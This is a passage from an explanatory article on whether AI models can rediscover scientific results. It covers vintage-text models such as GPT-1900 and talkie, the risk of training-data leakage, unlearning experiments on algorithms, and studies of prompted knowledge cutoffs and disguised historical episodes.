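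If the training data is public, testers can also search it for the target discovery. Without the data, they might try membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to estimate whether it trained on a particular text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which this barely beat chance. In some earlier experiments where the method seemed to work, the texts the model had trained on came from a different period than the texts it hadn't, so the method may have detected the age of the text instead.

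### One part per million

A leak too small for these tests could still contain the whole discovery. Talkie's training text has 260 billion tokens, and one part per million of that is

260,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 260,000 tokens.

Einstein's 1915 paper with the finished equations of general relativity is four pages long. If an English version came to about 3,000 tokens, a collection the size of talkie's with a 1911 cutoff could contain more than 80 copies even if 99.9999% of its tokens predated the cutoff. TypewriterLM's smaller collection could contain 18 at the same leakage rate. A developer can't tell in advance how many copies a model needs to learn the theory, so a low overall leakage rate does little to rule out that the model learned it from leaked text.

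The known leaks are much larger than one part per million. The later works that Kocur identified with certainty make up 400 parts per million of the Polish text. At that rate, a collection the size of talkie's would contain 104 million tokens of later material.

### Why leaks matter more for successes

Leaked knowledge gives a second explanation for a success. Suppose a model capable of discovering relativity would succeed in half of all tests, while an incapable one would succeed by luck in 1%. A success is then 50 times as likely with a capable model. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the answer leaked, and that a leak would let an incapable model succeed half the time. Its overall chance of success becomes

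0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108.

If the capable model still succeeds half the time, a success is now less than five times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. These figures are illustrative, but even a moderate suspicion of a leak can remove most of a success's value as evidence.

A possible leak weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a success. In this example, the incapable model is about twice as likely to fail as the capable one without a leak, and still 1.8 times as likely with a possible leak. If testers know that the answer leaked, a failure is stronger evidence against the model, because it could not produce the theory even with help.

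Strict filtering, by contrast, makes a success more convincing, but it makes a failure less informative if the filter also discarded papers the model needed. Developers with the resources to train two models could use a strictly filtered one to look for successes and a loosely filtered one to check whether failures persist when the model has more of the scientific record.

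## What have models trained on old text come up with?

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried to get a model trained on text from before 1900 to come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. He called the project *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) and the model GPT-1900. The model occasionally wrote something close to a modern idea, but usually failed. Other researchers have given models trained on old text easier tasks, such as writing short computer programs.

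### How Hla trained GPT-1900

GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of English books and newspapers, which is fewer than seven tokens per parameter. The model talkie had 20 tokens per parameter, and its training took nearly 50 times as much computation. On the harder set of school science questions, GPT-1900 scores no better than guessing.

Hla put the model through three more stages of training:

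1. He continued the pretraining on about 2,600 physics texts, so that it would learn more physics than general books and newspapers contain.
2. He trained it to hold a conversation, using about 53,000 pairs of instructions and answers written with a modern model. For the physics versions, Hla, who publishes his models under the username mhla, took out strong opinions and political positions. That left 32,489 pairs, according to mhla, in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*.
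3. He had it practise on physics problems while a modern model judge rewarded its better answers.

The third stage used REINFORCE, a standard method of training by rewards, as mhla notes in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. In its simplest form, the method changes the model's parameters after each answer by

η (r − b) ∇ log p(answer),

where r is the reward, b is the usual reward, η sets the size of the step, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. An answer that earns more than usual becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely.

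This method can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. A judge that knows modern physics could therefore turn a rare remark about packets of light into what looks like the model's considered view. Hla gives the photoelectric effect and blackbody radiation as examples of the observations this stage teaches the model to reason about, and both were among his four test problems. Success on those two would be weaker evidence than success on a problem the judge had never graded.

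Hla also had many versions to choose from. mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts*, a collection of experimental models, contains 15 whose names refer to reinforcement learning (training by rewards). He published the copy of version 6 saved when its score on his physics evaluation peaked at 0.58, and he rates version 11 higher. Choosing a model at its peak score overstates its ability. For example, if 20 saved copies were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score would typically be almost 0.06 above the copies' true level.

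### The four problems

Hla chose four problems that physicists solved between 1900 and 1915. In each case the physics of the nineteenth century led to a wrong expectation:

| Problem | What the older physics implied | What the model had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbody radiation, the glow of hot objects | A hot object should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies | Matter and light exchange energy in fixed amounts that depend on frequency |
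| The photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal | Brighter light should give each electron more energy | Light delivers its energy in separate units |
| Special relativity | The measured speed of light should depend on motion through the ether | Observers in relative motion disagree about time |
| General relativity | Gravity is a force between masses | Gravity results from the curvature of space and time |

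His prompts described observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect. For general relativity, he supplied Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating lift, according to 张's summary of a September 2026 *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball. The model therefore did not have to find the problems or come up with the thought experiment.

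The first problem shows how specific a correct answer has to be. In the older theory, each possible vibration of light inside a hot oven has an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to the number of high-frequency vibrations, so the total energy is infinite. In 1900 Max Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in amounts of hf, where f is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy becomes

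hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1).

At low frequencies this energy is almost exactly kT. At a frequency where hf is ten times kT, it is only 0.045% of kT, because a single unit of energy is far more than the heat of the oven usually supplies. A model that only suggested some limit at high frequencies would have identified the problem without solving it.

Einstein applied the same constant to the photoelectric effect in 1905. If light of frequency f carries energy in units of hf, and an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with

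K = hf − W.

An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts of energy to escape from sodium. A unit of violet light carries about 3.1, so an electron it frees can leave with up to 0.8. A unit of red light carries only about 1.8, so in this account red light frees no electrons from sodium, however bright it is. Brighter violet light frees more electrons but does not make them faster.

Testers also need to be careful about the dates of observations. Heinrich Hertz noticed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard did not report until 1902 that the brightness of the light does not affect the speed of the electrons. Including Lenard's finding in a prompt gives a model with a 1900 cutoff the most important clue. Benrimoh and colleagues would allow testers to provide the finding, since physicists of 1900 could have done the experiment, but only after the model had requested that experiment.

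### Light in pieces

GPT-1900's most striking answers concerned light. One described it as made of "disconnected parts". 张 recounts that, in response to the photoelectric effect, the model also proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Both answers sound like Einstein's light quanta, but neither connects the energy of a piece of light with its colour, the link that explains the photoelectric effect.

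The phrases also have older sources. Isaac Newton thought that light was a stream of tiny particles, and books discussed his theory throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, often to explain why physicists had abandoned it. Soon after X-rays were discovered in 1895, George Stokes argued that X-rays were a series of separate pulses in the ether. A model that had read about either theory could describe light as coming in pieces without having made any progress towards quantum mechanics.

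A tester could tell the explanations apart by asking a further question, such as what happens when the light becomes much brighter but stays the same colour. Einstein's theory predicts that more electrons come out but their top speed does not change. Newton's theory does not give a definite answer, because it does not tie a particle's energy to the colour of the light as Einstein's does.

### Gravity and the ether

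GPT-1900's answer to the lift problem was that gravity pulls on the medium that carries light. This correctly implies that gravity bends light, but it keeps the ether and treats gravity as an ordinary force.

The thought experiment rules out that kind of explanation, because light also appears to bend in a lift accelerating through empty space, where no gravity pulls on the ether. Light crosses a lift three metres wide in about ten billionths of a second. If the lift accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which objects fall on Earth, the floor gains

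½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

on the light in that time, which is less than a third of the width of a proton. GPT-1900's explanation covers only a lift standing on Earth. It misses the equivalence of the two cases, even though the prompt had described the experiment from which Einstein drew it.

The failures are more typical than these answers. According to 张, GPT-1900 could produce plausible physics language, but it was mostly imitating the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. Hla also interprets the results cautiously. They are compatible with a small model that can't reason through a physics problem, and they provide little evidence about what a stronger vintage model would do.

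Bad scans and scarce text may not be the only obstacles. 张 describes a test by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues. They gave a model trained for orbital mechanics simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. The simulated data had no scanning errors or missing journals, so the failure must have had another cause.

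### A preference for classical physics

Hla also measured which concepts GPT-1900 found more probable, without waiting for it to write an answer. One can give a model the same opening, attach either a modern or a classical ending, and calculate

log-odds = ln(p_modern / p_classical),

where p is the probability of each ending under the model. A value of zero means that the two are equally probable. A value of −2 would mean that the classical ending is about seven times as probable as the modern one.

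GPT-1900 favored the classical concepts, and did so more strongly after its extra training on physics texts. The people who wrote those texts believed in classical physics, and the model was learning to predict what they wrote. Most physicists of 1900 would have favored the same concepts. This creates a difficulty for anyone building such a model, because it needs to learn a good deal of physics to identify what is wrong with it, but learning by imitation also makes the accepted answer more probable. Training by rewards can make the new answer more probable instead, but only if the judge has some basis for scoring that answer higher, and Hla's judge could draw on knowledge of which answer had turned out to be right.

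The log-odds figures also help interpret the remarks about light. If a model assigns the classical idea a higher probability but occasionally writes about disconnected parts, the remark may be one of its less likely outputs.

Word frequency can distort log-odds. "Wave" was a common word in nineteenth-century physics and "quantum" was rare, so a model might give the classical ending a higher probability just because of its vocabulary. Testers can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each ending in ordinary words. They can also compare the log-odds with and without the experimental evidence in the prompt. If the evidence makes the modern ending more probable, the model has responded in the right direction, even if the classical ending is still more probable.

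### Which version gave the answers?

The standard version of GPT-1900 was built on a base model (the model after general pretraining) whose training data included some text from after 1900, as Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. He therefore trained a second line of models from a separate base that used only pre-1900 text. He also filtered the physics texts for this line and trained on them for five passes.

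None of Hla's notes on the models identifies the version that wrote the published answers. The evidence points towards the standard line:

- mhla's notes on the conversation model describe it as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, versions 6 and 11. Its own physics training used texts from before 1905, five years later than the name suggests.
- Versions 6 and 11 are the ones he presents as milestones, and their training history starts from GPT-1900's 22-billion-token base.
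- He filed the models trained only on pre-1900 text in mhla's drafts collection, under a warning that its contents are "not for general use".

This evidence is circumstantial, since Hla could have taken his published answers from a draft. The notes are also inconsistent. Those on the standard models describe the base as pre-1900 text, while those on the stricter line mention the later material. They also differ on which conversation training came before version 6.

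The five extra years make a large difference for some of the problems. Planck presented his explanation of blackbody radiation in December 1900, so physics texts from the next four years could contain the answer to the first problem. J. J. Thomson suggested in *Electricity and Matter*, lectures published in 1904, that the front of a light wave might resemble bright specks on a dark background more than an evenly lit surface. Besides Newton, a model trained on that book would have a much closer source for the idea that light comes in disconnected parts. Larmor's *Aether and Matter* (1900) and Lorentz's 1904 paper, also from those years, together contain most of the mathematics of special relativity.

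The training text is less likely to have contained the answer to the lift problem. Einstein did not connect gravity with acceleration until 1907, so correctly dated text from before 1905 could not have given the model that idea. Later text in the standard base might have, depending on how late that text runs.

Hla has made both lines of models public, so other researchers could settle much of this by giving each the same prompts many times. If the idea that light comes in pieces appeared about as often in answers from the stricter line, the later texts would not be needed to explain it. If the idea disappeared, those texts would be the likely source, although the two lines also differ in their final training.

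### GPT-1905 and other later models

Hla's next model, GPT-1905, is better suited to rediscovering special relativity. It has the same design as GPT-1900 but learned from about 40 billion tokens published before 1905, nearly twice as many. mhla describes it in *GPT-1905* as knowing Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. With this cutoff, Planck's solution is already known, and the photoelectric effect becomes a fairer test because the literature includes Lenard's results but not Einstein's explanation. Special relativity is easier to rediscover than with a 1900 cutoff because Lorentz had nearly finished the equations.

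Hla has released GPT-1905 only as a base model, without training it to answer questions. He suggests "The luminiferous aether" as a prompt, and reports no attempt to have the model rediscover anything. Researchers could still measure its log-odds, since that doesn't require it to answer questions. Comparing them with those of GPT-1900 might show whether the literature of 1900 to 1904 made Einstein's conclusions easier to reach, though GPT-1905's larger training set would complicate the comparison.

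A later cutoff does not guarantee a better model. Hla also trained GPT-1964 on text from 1900 to 1964, but warns in *GPT-1964* that the model is "mostly useless" because it learned too much from newspapers and writes like a newspaper. Its books stop at 1922, so anything it learned about the quantum mechanics of the later 1920s had to come from journalists. The training text of a model like this covers the atomic bomb but probably not the physics needed to make the next discovery.

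For general relativity, a cutoff shortly before 1915 is more useful. One candidate with a suitable cutoff is *Bellechat*, which its developer, davidfish-g, describes in *bellechat*. It has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 13.3 billion tokens published before 1914, including the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But it is less than half the size of GPT-1900 and is meant to converse like an articulate person of 1913. TypewriterLM has a similar cutoff and more than twice GPT-1900's parameters, so it would be a better choice for repeating the lift problem. Hla's appears to be the only published attempt so far to test a vintage model on relativity.

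### Talkie's view of the future

Talkie's cutoff is too late to test whether it could rediscover relativity, but its developers have tested it in other ways. Its surprisal for *New York Times* events rose after 1930 and later levelled off. Levine and colleagues describe this work as an early attempt to study how a vintage model anticipates the future. They want to find out how fast forecasts get worse for more distant events, and how much they improve with larger models.

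Talkie could have lower surprisal for the 1930s than for the 1960s without foreseeing any events. The news of the 1930s is easier to predict because it involved many of the same countries, politicians and institutions as that of the 1920s, while news from the 1960s involved spacecraft and computers. Leaked text may also lower talkie's surprisal, since 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

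A stricter test would compare the probabilities a model assigns to the real event and to an alternative described in nearly identical words. For the 1948 US presidential election, the two sentences could be "Truman defeated Dewey" and "Dewey defeated Truman", the outcome many commentators expected. Both contain the same three words, so unfamiliar vocabulary would affect the result less. In physics, researchers could compare a correct prediction of general relativity with the corresponding prediction of a rejected theory.

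### Circuits and logic

The writer Robin Sloan informally tested talkie on an idea from after its cutoff. George Boole had turned logic into a kind of algebra in the nineteenth century, with statements that are either true or false. Claude Shannon showed in a 1937 thesis that this algebra also describes electrical switches. Current flows through two switches in a row only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and", and through two switches side by side if at least one is closed, which corresponds to "or". Engineers have designed digital circuits on this principle ever since.

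Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to Boole's logic. Its answer was "I think not", followed by the claim that the propositions of logic cannot be illustrated with electricity. Sloan's question already contained the connection that Shannon is famous for, so a good answer only required recognising that it was promising. The philosopher Charles Peirce had made the same connection in 1886, when he described switching circuits for logic in a letter to a former student.

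Sloan does not consider this a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to work through a problem at length, trying out ideas and backtracking. One short reply is also very little evidence. Even a yes might have been mere agreement with the questioner, so talkie would also have had to describe the switches in series and in parallel to show that it understood why.

### Learning to program from examples

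Levine and colleagues had more success with programming, which they tested systematically using HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Python dates from 1991 and appears in no pre-1931 text, so they put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They tested vintage models of different sizes and compared each with a modern model of the same design trained on web text.

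Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. This is generous, but it is less misleading here than in a test on relativity, because a computer can run each program and check its output without anyone having to judge whether a vague answer was on the right track.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included computer code. The vintage models' correct programs were all either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to a program they had been shown.

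The best example involves a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included a function that encodes a message in this way and asked for one that decodes it. If the letters have numbers from 0 to 25, encoding replaces a letter x with

(x + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means that the count starts again at 0 after 25. The letter y is number 24, so it becomes 29 − 26 = 3, which is d. Decoding has to use (x − 5) mod 26, which turns 3 into −2 and then into 24, or y again. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which was all that was needed.

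Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, meaning operations that undo one another. There is some support for that, since the function contains two plus signs and talkie changed the correct one. Changing the other, which is used to convert the number back into a letter, would have broken the program. But with 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and makes small random changes could also find the solution. One could check this by counting how often talkie makes the same change when the prompt asks for something other than decoding.

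Even on the favourable reading, talkie applied an old idea in an unfamiliar notation rather than inventing something. Old books explain both ciphers and subtraction, and the prompt supplied the programming language and nearly all of the answer. A vintage model would need the same ability to use experimental results or mathematics that were not in its training data. Levine and colleagues found that the vintage models improved slowly but steadily at the programming task as they were trained with more computing, so the larger models the team plans should be better at it.

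## Can a discovery be removed from a modern model instead?

Modern models reason far better than vintage ones, but their training data includes the discoveries they would be tested on. If testers could remove one discovery from a modern model and leave everything else in place, they could test whether a strong model can rediscover it. They would also not need to collect, date and clean old documents.

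Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed such a test but reported no experiments. Developers mostly use unlearning to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions from a model. Yang's test would use it to remove a known scientific result. The model would then try to derive the result again using only basic axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a set of hidden software tests would determine whether it had succeeded.

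### What would have to go

A model can often reconstruct a deleted fact from related facts that remain. Yang therefore wants to remove the result's whole "forget-closure", which also contains its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the indirect chains of reasoning from which a model could recover it. For special relativity, the list would be long:

| Part of the forget-closure | Example | Difficulty |
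|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | Einstein's 1905 paper, textbook derivations | Easy to identify, but very numerous |
| Paraphrases | "Moving clocks run slow" | They also appear in novels, films and jokes |
| Intermediate results | Lorentz's transformations | Physicists had them by 1904, so the model should keep them |
| Indirect routes | Particle lifetimes, satellite clocks | They are ordinary facts in other subjects |
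| Equivalent formulations | Minkowski's spacetime | Advanced textbooks use it to teach electromagnetism |

Facts about muons could give a model an indirect route back to relativity. Muons form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere, and at rest they last about 2.2 millionths of a second on average. Light travels about 660 metres in that time, yet many muons produced some 15 kilometres up reach the ground. A model that kept these figures after relativity was removed could infer that fast-moving muons last longer, a clue that nobody had in 1905.

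Engineering manuals contain similar clues. Clocks on navigation satellites lose about 7 microseconds a day because of their speed and gain about 45 because gravity is weaker at their height, so engineers correct for a net gain of about 38. Chemists explain the colour of gold by relativistic effects on its electrons. The definition of the metre fixes the speed of light, which makes sense only if all observers measure the same speed. Words such as "spacetime" and "relativistic" would have to go too, but "light-year" is older than the theory and could stay.

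Later physics also uses an approach that Einstein did much to establish, in which physicists build theories by asking what should look the same to every observer. A model still trained on quantum field theory would have many examples of this approach succeeding in its training data, whereas a physicist in 1904 had not seen them. Removing everything that teaches the approach would remove much of modern physics, and the model might then reason about physics no better than a vintage model.

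The definition also has a logical problem. If a result follows from a set of axioms, those axioms begin a chain of reasoning that leads to it, so the forget-closure, taken literally, would include the axioms that Yang wants to give the model. A tester has to decide how close to the result a fact must be to count as part of the answer, and that decision sets the difficulty of the test.

One of Yang's examples shows how easily the line between a discovery and the knowledge left in the model can shift. Yang suggests removing the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast procedure for finding a word in a text, and having the model derive it from first principles, for instance by reasoning about prefix functions. A prefix function records how the beginning of a word recurs later in the same word. This is the main idea of KMP, so a model that still knows about prefix functions already has most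 of the answer.

Yang proposes checking for leftover knowledge by asking the model about the result indirectly, looking for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and briefly retraining the model on a little related material. If the knowledge returns quickly, the unlearning only suppressed it.

### Removing algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with algorithms from computer science. The paper's first version, from April 2026, covered ten algorithms and three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Unlearning requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot apply it to the strongest models, whose parameters companies keep private.

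For each algorithm, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model with a reward method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a question about the algorithm, and a judge model gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer gets a 1 only if it is readable, reveals nothing about the algorithm and contains no garbled algorithm names. As in Hla's training of GPT-1900, answers that get a higher reward than usual become more probable. Here, each answer's reward is compared with those of the other answers to the same question.

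At first, nearly every answer revealed the algorithm and scored 0, so the model had no useful differences in score to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore began by training it on example refusals, mixed with ordinary mathematics and programming examples to preserve its other abilities.

The model then received a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves. It could run code, submit a program, and revise it if it failed. A program passed only if it gave correct results within time and memory limits. Each model had 128 attempts at each level of help, spread over eight versions of the problem.

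Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two square grids of numbers, illustrates the hint levels. The usual method splits each grid into quarters and needs eight smaller multiplications. Strassen's needs only seven, which reduces the work from about n³ steps to about n^2.81 for grids with n rows. Without a hint, the model gets only the problem statement, which specifies the required speed. The general hint suggests splitting the grids and using fewer than eight multiplications. The step-by-step hint gives the seven products and explains how to combine them, so the model only has to write the code.

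The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the best of the three models. The figures before unlearning come from a revised version of the study released later in 2026.

| Algorithm and its purpose | Before unlearning, no hint (%) | After, no hint (%) | After, general hint (%) | After, step-by-step hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray: order binary numbers so that neighbours differ in one digit | 98.4 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
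| Euclidean: greatest common divisor | 100.0 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall: shortest routes between all points | 74.2 | 44.5 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra: shortest routes from one point | 100.0 | 22.7 | 83.6 | 98.4 |
| Bellman–Ford: the same, allowing negative lengths | 86.7 | 15.6 | 64.8 | 92.2 |
| Moore vote: majority item in a list | 96.1 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Prim: cheapest network joining all points | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
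| Manacher: longest palindrome in a text | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| KMP: find a word in a text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Strassen: multiply grids of numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without hints, the model recovered five of the ten algorithms at least once, with an average success rate of 21.8%. The other two models averaged 3.9% and 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can reinvent some algorithms but struggle with those that need a less obvious idea.

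Not all of the zeros support that conclusion. The model could not produce Strassen's algorithm without hints even before unlearning, so its later failure is not evidence about its ability to invent. With the step-by-step hint, the model always produced KMP before unlearning, but only 18% of the time afterwards. Following step-by-step instructions requires no invention, so unlearning must have done more than remove an idea. It may have damaged related skills, or the reward for not revealing KMP may have taught the model to avoid writing it.

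After Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on the problem itself, it did produce Strassen's algorithm when given the step-by-step hint, solving five of the eight versions. Because the hint contained the seven products, the model had improved at coding rather than made a discovery.

A successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm looks more like problem-solving. The model began by noting that Bellman–Ford, which had not been removed from it, is slow on densely connected networks. Its first program, which worked through the points in a queue, was also too slow. By the tenth round, it was using a simple search for the nearest unvisited point, but the program gave wrong answers. In the eleventh, it corrected how it marked points as visited, and the program passed. In another attempt, the model first sorted the points at every step, then tried something like Floyd–Warshall, and at round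 30 was still submitting variations that ran too slowly.

But the problem statement gave the model a hint by asking for an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of points, which implied that one existed. Benrimoh and colleagues would not allow such a hint. The unlearning had also targeted only Dijkstra's algorithm, so the model had presumably kept Prim's, which repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited point in almost the same way. Yang's definition, read strictly, would require removing both.

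### How much was really removed?

The revised version covers 20 algorithms and uses Gemma-4-12B instead of the 14-billion-parameter model. It also replaces the term "reinvention" with the more cautious "recovery". Nearly half of the algorithms were not recovered without hints.

To check the unlearning, Zhao and colleagues asked each model questions about the removed algorithm and had a judge look for any sign of it in the reasoning and the answer. On average, 90% to 96% of the responses showed no sign of it, depending on the model. For Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the figure was only 72%, so that model's successes with the algorithm may partly come from memory.

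Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not guarantee complete removal and that the resulting model may differ from one trained without the algorithm. They treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the model's ability to invent, since leftover knowledge can only help. This assumes that unlearning does not otherwise weaken the model, but Gemma-4-12B's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68% after unlearning, and to 46% in the worst case. A model weakened that much might fail to invent something that an undamaged model without the knowledge could have found.

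### Blocking the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried preventing the model from writing the algorithm's name, without changing its parameters. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers set the scores of certain tokens to minus infinity, so the model could never choose them. To block Dijkstra's name in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they had to block 42 tokens, partly because the model switched to misspellings such as "Dijsktra" and to the names of related algorithms.

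This lowered success rates by an average of 23 percentage points across four models, the largest of which had 31 billion parameters. The effect varied widely between algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still always found Euclid's algorithm, but its success rate on Manacher's algorithm fell from 94.5% to 18%. On Stoer–Wagner, which finds the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, it fell from 69.5% to zero. In one of those failures, the model calculated the smallest total weight that would cut off a single point, which is an easier problem.

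Some of the decline may come from losing ordinary notation. The tokens blocked for Dijkstra's algorithm include the capital letters E and V, which programmers use for the edges and vertices of a network. Scores on general tests also fell, by 3.7 points in programming and 6 in mathematics, but these declines are too small to explain a drop from 69.5% to zero.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on names to retrieve what they know. The blocked models often could not produce algorithms that were still in their parameters, so a failure after unlearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

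### Thought collapse

When a program failed and the model received no explanation, its later attempts grew shorter and contained fewer ideas. Sometimes it stopped working on the problem or attributed the failure to the testing software. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". To counter it, they added a verifier, a model that reads the failed program and explains what went wrong. By default, the verifier is another copy of the unlearned model, so it cannot easily pass on the missing algorithm.

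In the revised study, the verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate without hints from 20.5% to 30.1%. Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the verifier raised it to 36.6%, although a verifier that knows the algorithm could also give hints. The model recovered half of the algorithms at least once with either verifier or none, so feedback helped it finish programs more often but did not widen the range of algorithms it could find.

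The first few rounds of an attempt usually determined whether the model could find an algorithm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's initial direction matters most and that later feedback mainly refines it. If so, testers who want to give a model a fair chance should use more of their computing power on new attempts and less on long revisions.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were an earlier year takes almost no effort. Researchers who test forecasts have studied these prompted cutoffs closely because they want to use past events as test questions.

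*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could follow an instruction to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president, and about 70% of the time on new words and meanings, such as "TikTok". It worked only 19.2% of the time when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should place the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

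A discovery test resembles the Olympics question because the model's knowledge of what Einstein found can guide every step of its answer, even if the test never asks about it. Models trained to reason did better on these questions, but DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded only about 70% of the time.

Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a selection of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought in later events. That is a problem for a discovery test, where the model has to reason at length.

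Asai and colleagues also asked a Llama model whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The right answer was always no, so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. The best instructions produced that answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for a plain cutoff.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events before the models' real cutoffs and some about events after. They scored each forecast by (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the models had ignored what they knew, they would have done equally well on both groups of questions. Instructing them to do so closed only 48% of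 the gap between the groups.

Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were just harder by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have known about. Two models are a small sample, but this pattern fits leaked knowledge better than a difference in difficulty.

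Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. The reasoning-trained models mentioned nothing from after the cutoff in 98.8% of their written reasoning, yet their gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Similarly, a model told that the year is 1904 could write a derivation of relativity that never mentions Einstein and still choose the right starting assumptions because it has already learned the theory they lead to. Li and colleagues recommend testing a model only on events after its real cutoff, and testers can apply the same rule to scientific papers.

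Asking the model what it knows is no more reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 facts about the US economy. When told to answer as of a past date, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge in 1% of its answers, down from 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a check that does not require knowing the right answer. For example, they gave a model economic statistics from 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked it to forecast interest rates a year ahead. They then repeated the request, changing only the supposed current date, which they moved far into the future. A model that obeyed the cutoff should make the same forecasts both times, and none of those tested did. This is a warning sign, not proof of a leak, because a forecaster missing decades of history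 could reasonably answer differently from one missing three years.

### Disguising the episode

Testers can also leave a model's knowledge intact and try to stop the model from recognising the problem. An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model five pairs of competing explanations, three from the history of science and two they made up. In each pair, the model had to pick the reinterpretation, the explanation that accounts for the same observations with less theoretical structure.

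In one condition, the explanations kept their real names. In the others, the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label and either included or left out statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The model answered each question 12 times per condition, and guessing would score 50%.

| Pair of explanations | Named (%) | Disguised, with statistics (%) | Disguised, without statistics (%) |
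|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust, for faint supernovae | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two made-up cases | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 87 | 48 | 53 |

According to the paper, the model was recalling the episodes, not judging the explanations, though the paper limits this conclusion to the five cases. The made-up cases make memory a less complete explanation. They have no history to recall, yet the model scored 83% when they had names and well below chance when they did not. Meaningful names may make an argument easier to follow. If so, disguising an episode makes the problem harder as well as less familiar, so a lower score does not measure how much the model relied on memory.

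The model recognised the disguised theory of relativity by its algebra. The expression 1/√(1 − v²), with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light, appears throughout the theory, and changing the letters does not hide it. This makes relativity, the favourite target for knowledge-cutoff tests, especially hard to disguise.

A tester could get around this by changing the physics as well as the names. Suppose that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that space and time are uniform, with no preferred direction in space. The rule for converting times between observers then has the form

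t′ = (t − Kux)/√(1 − Ku²),

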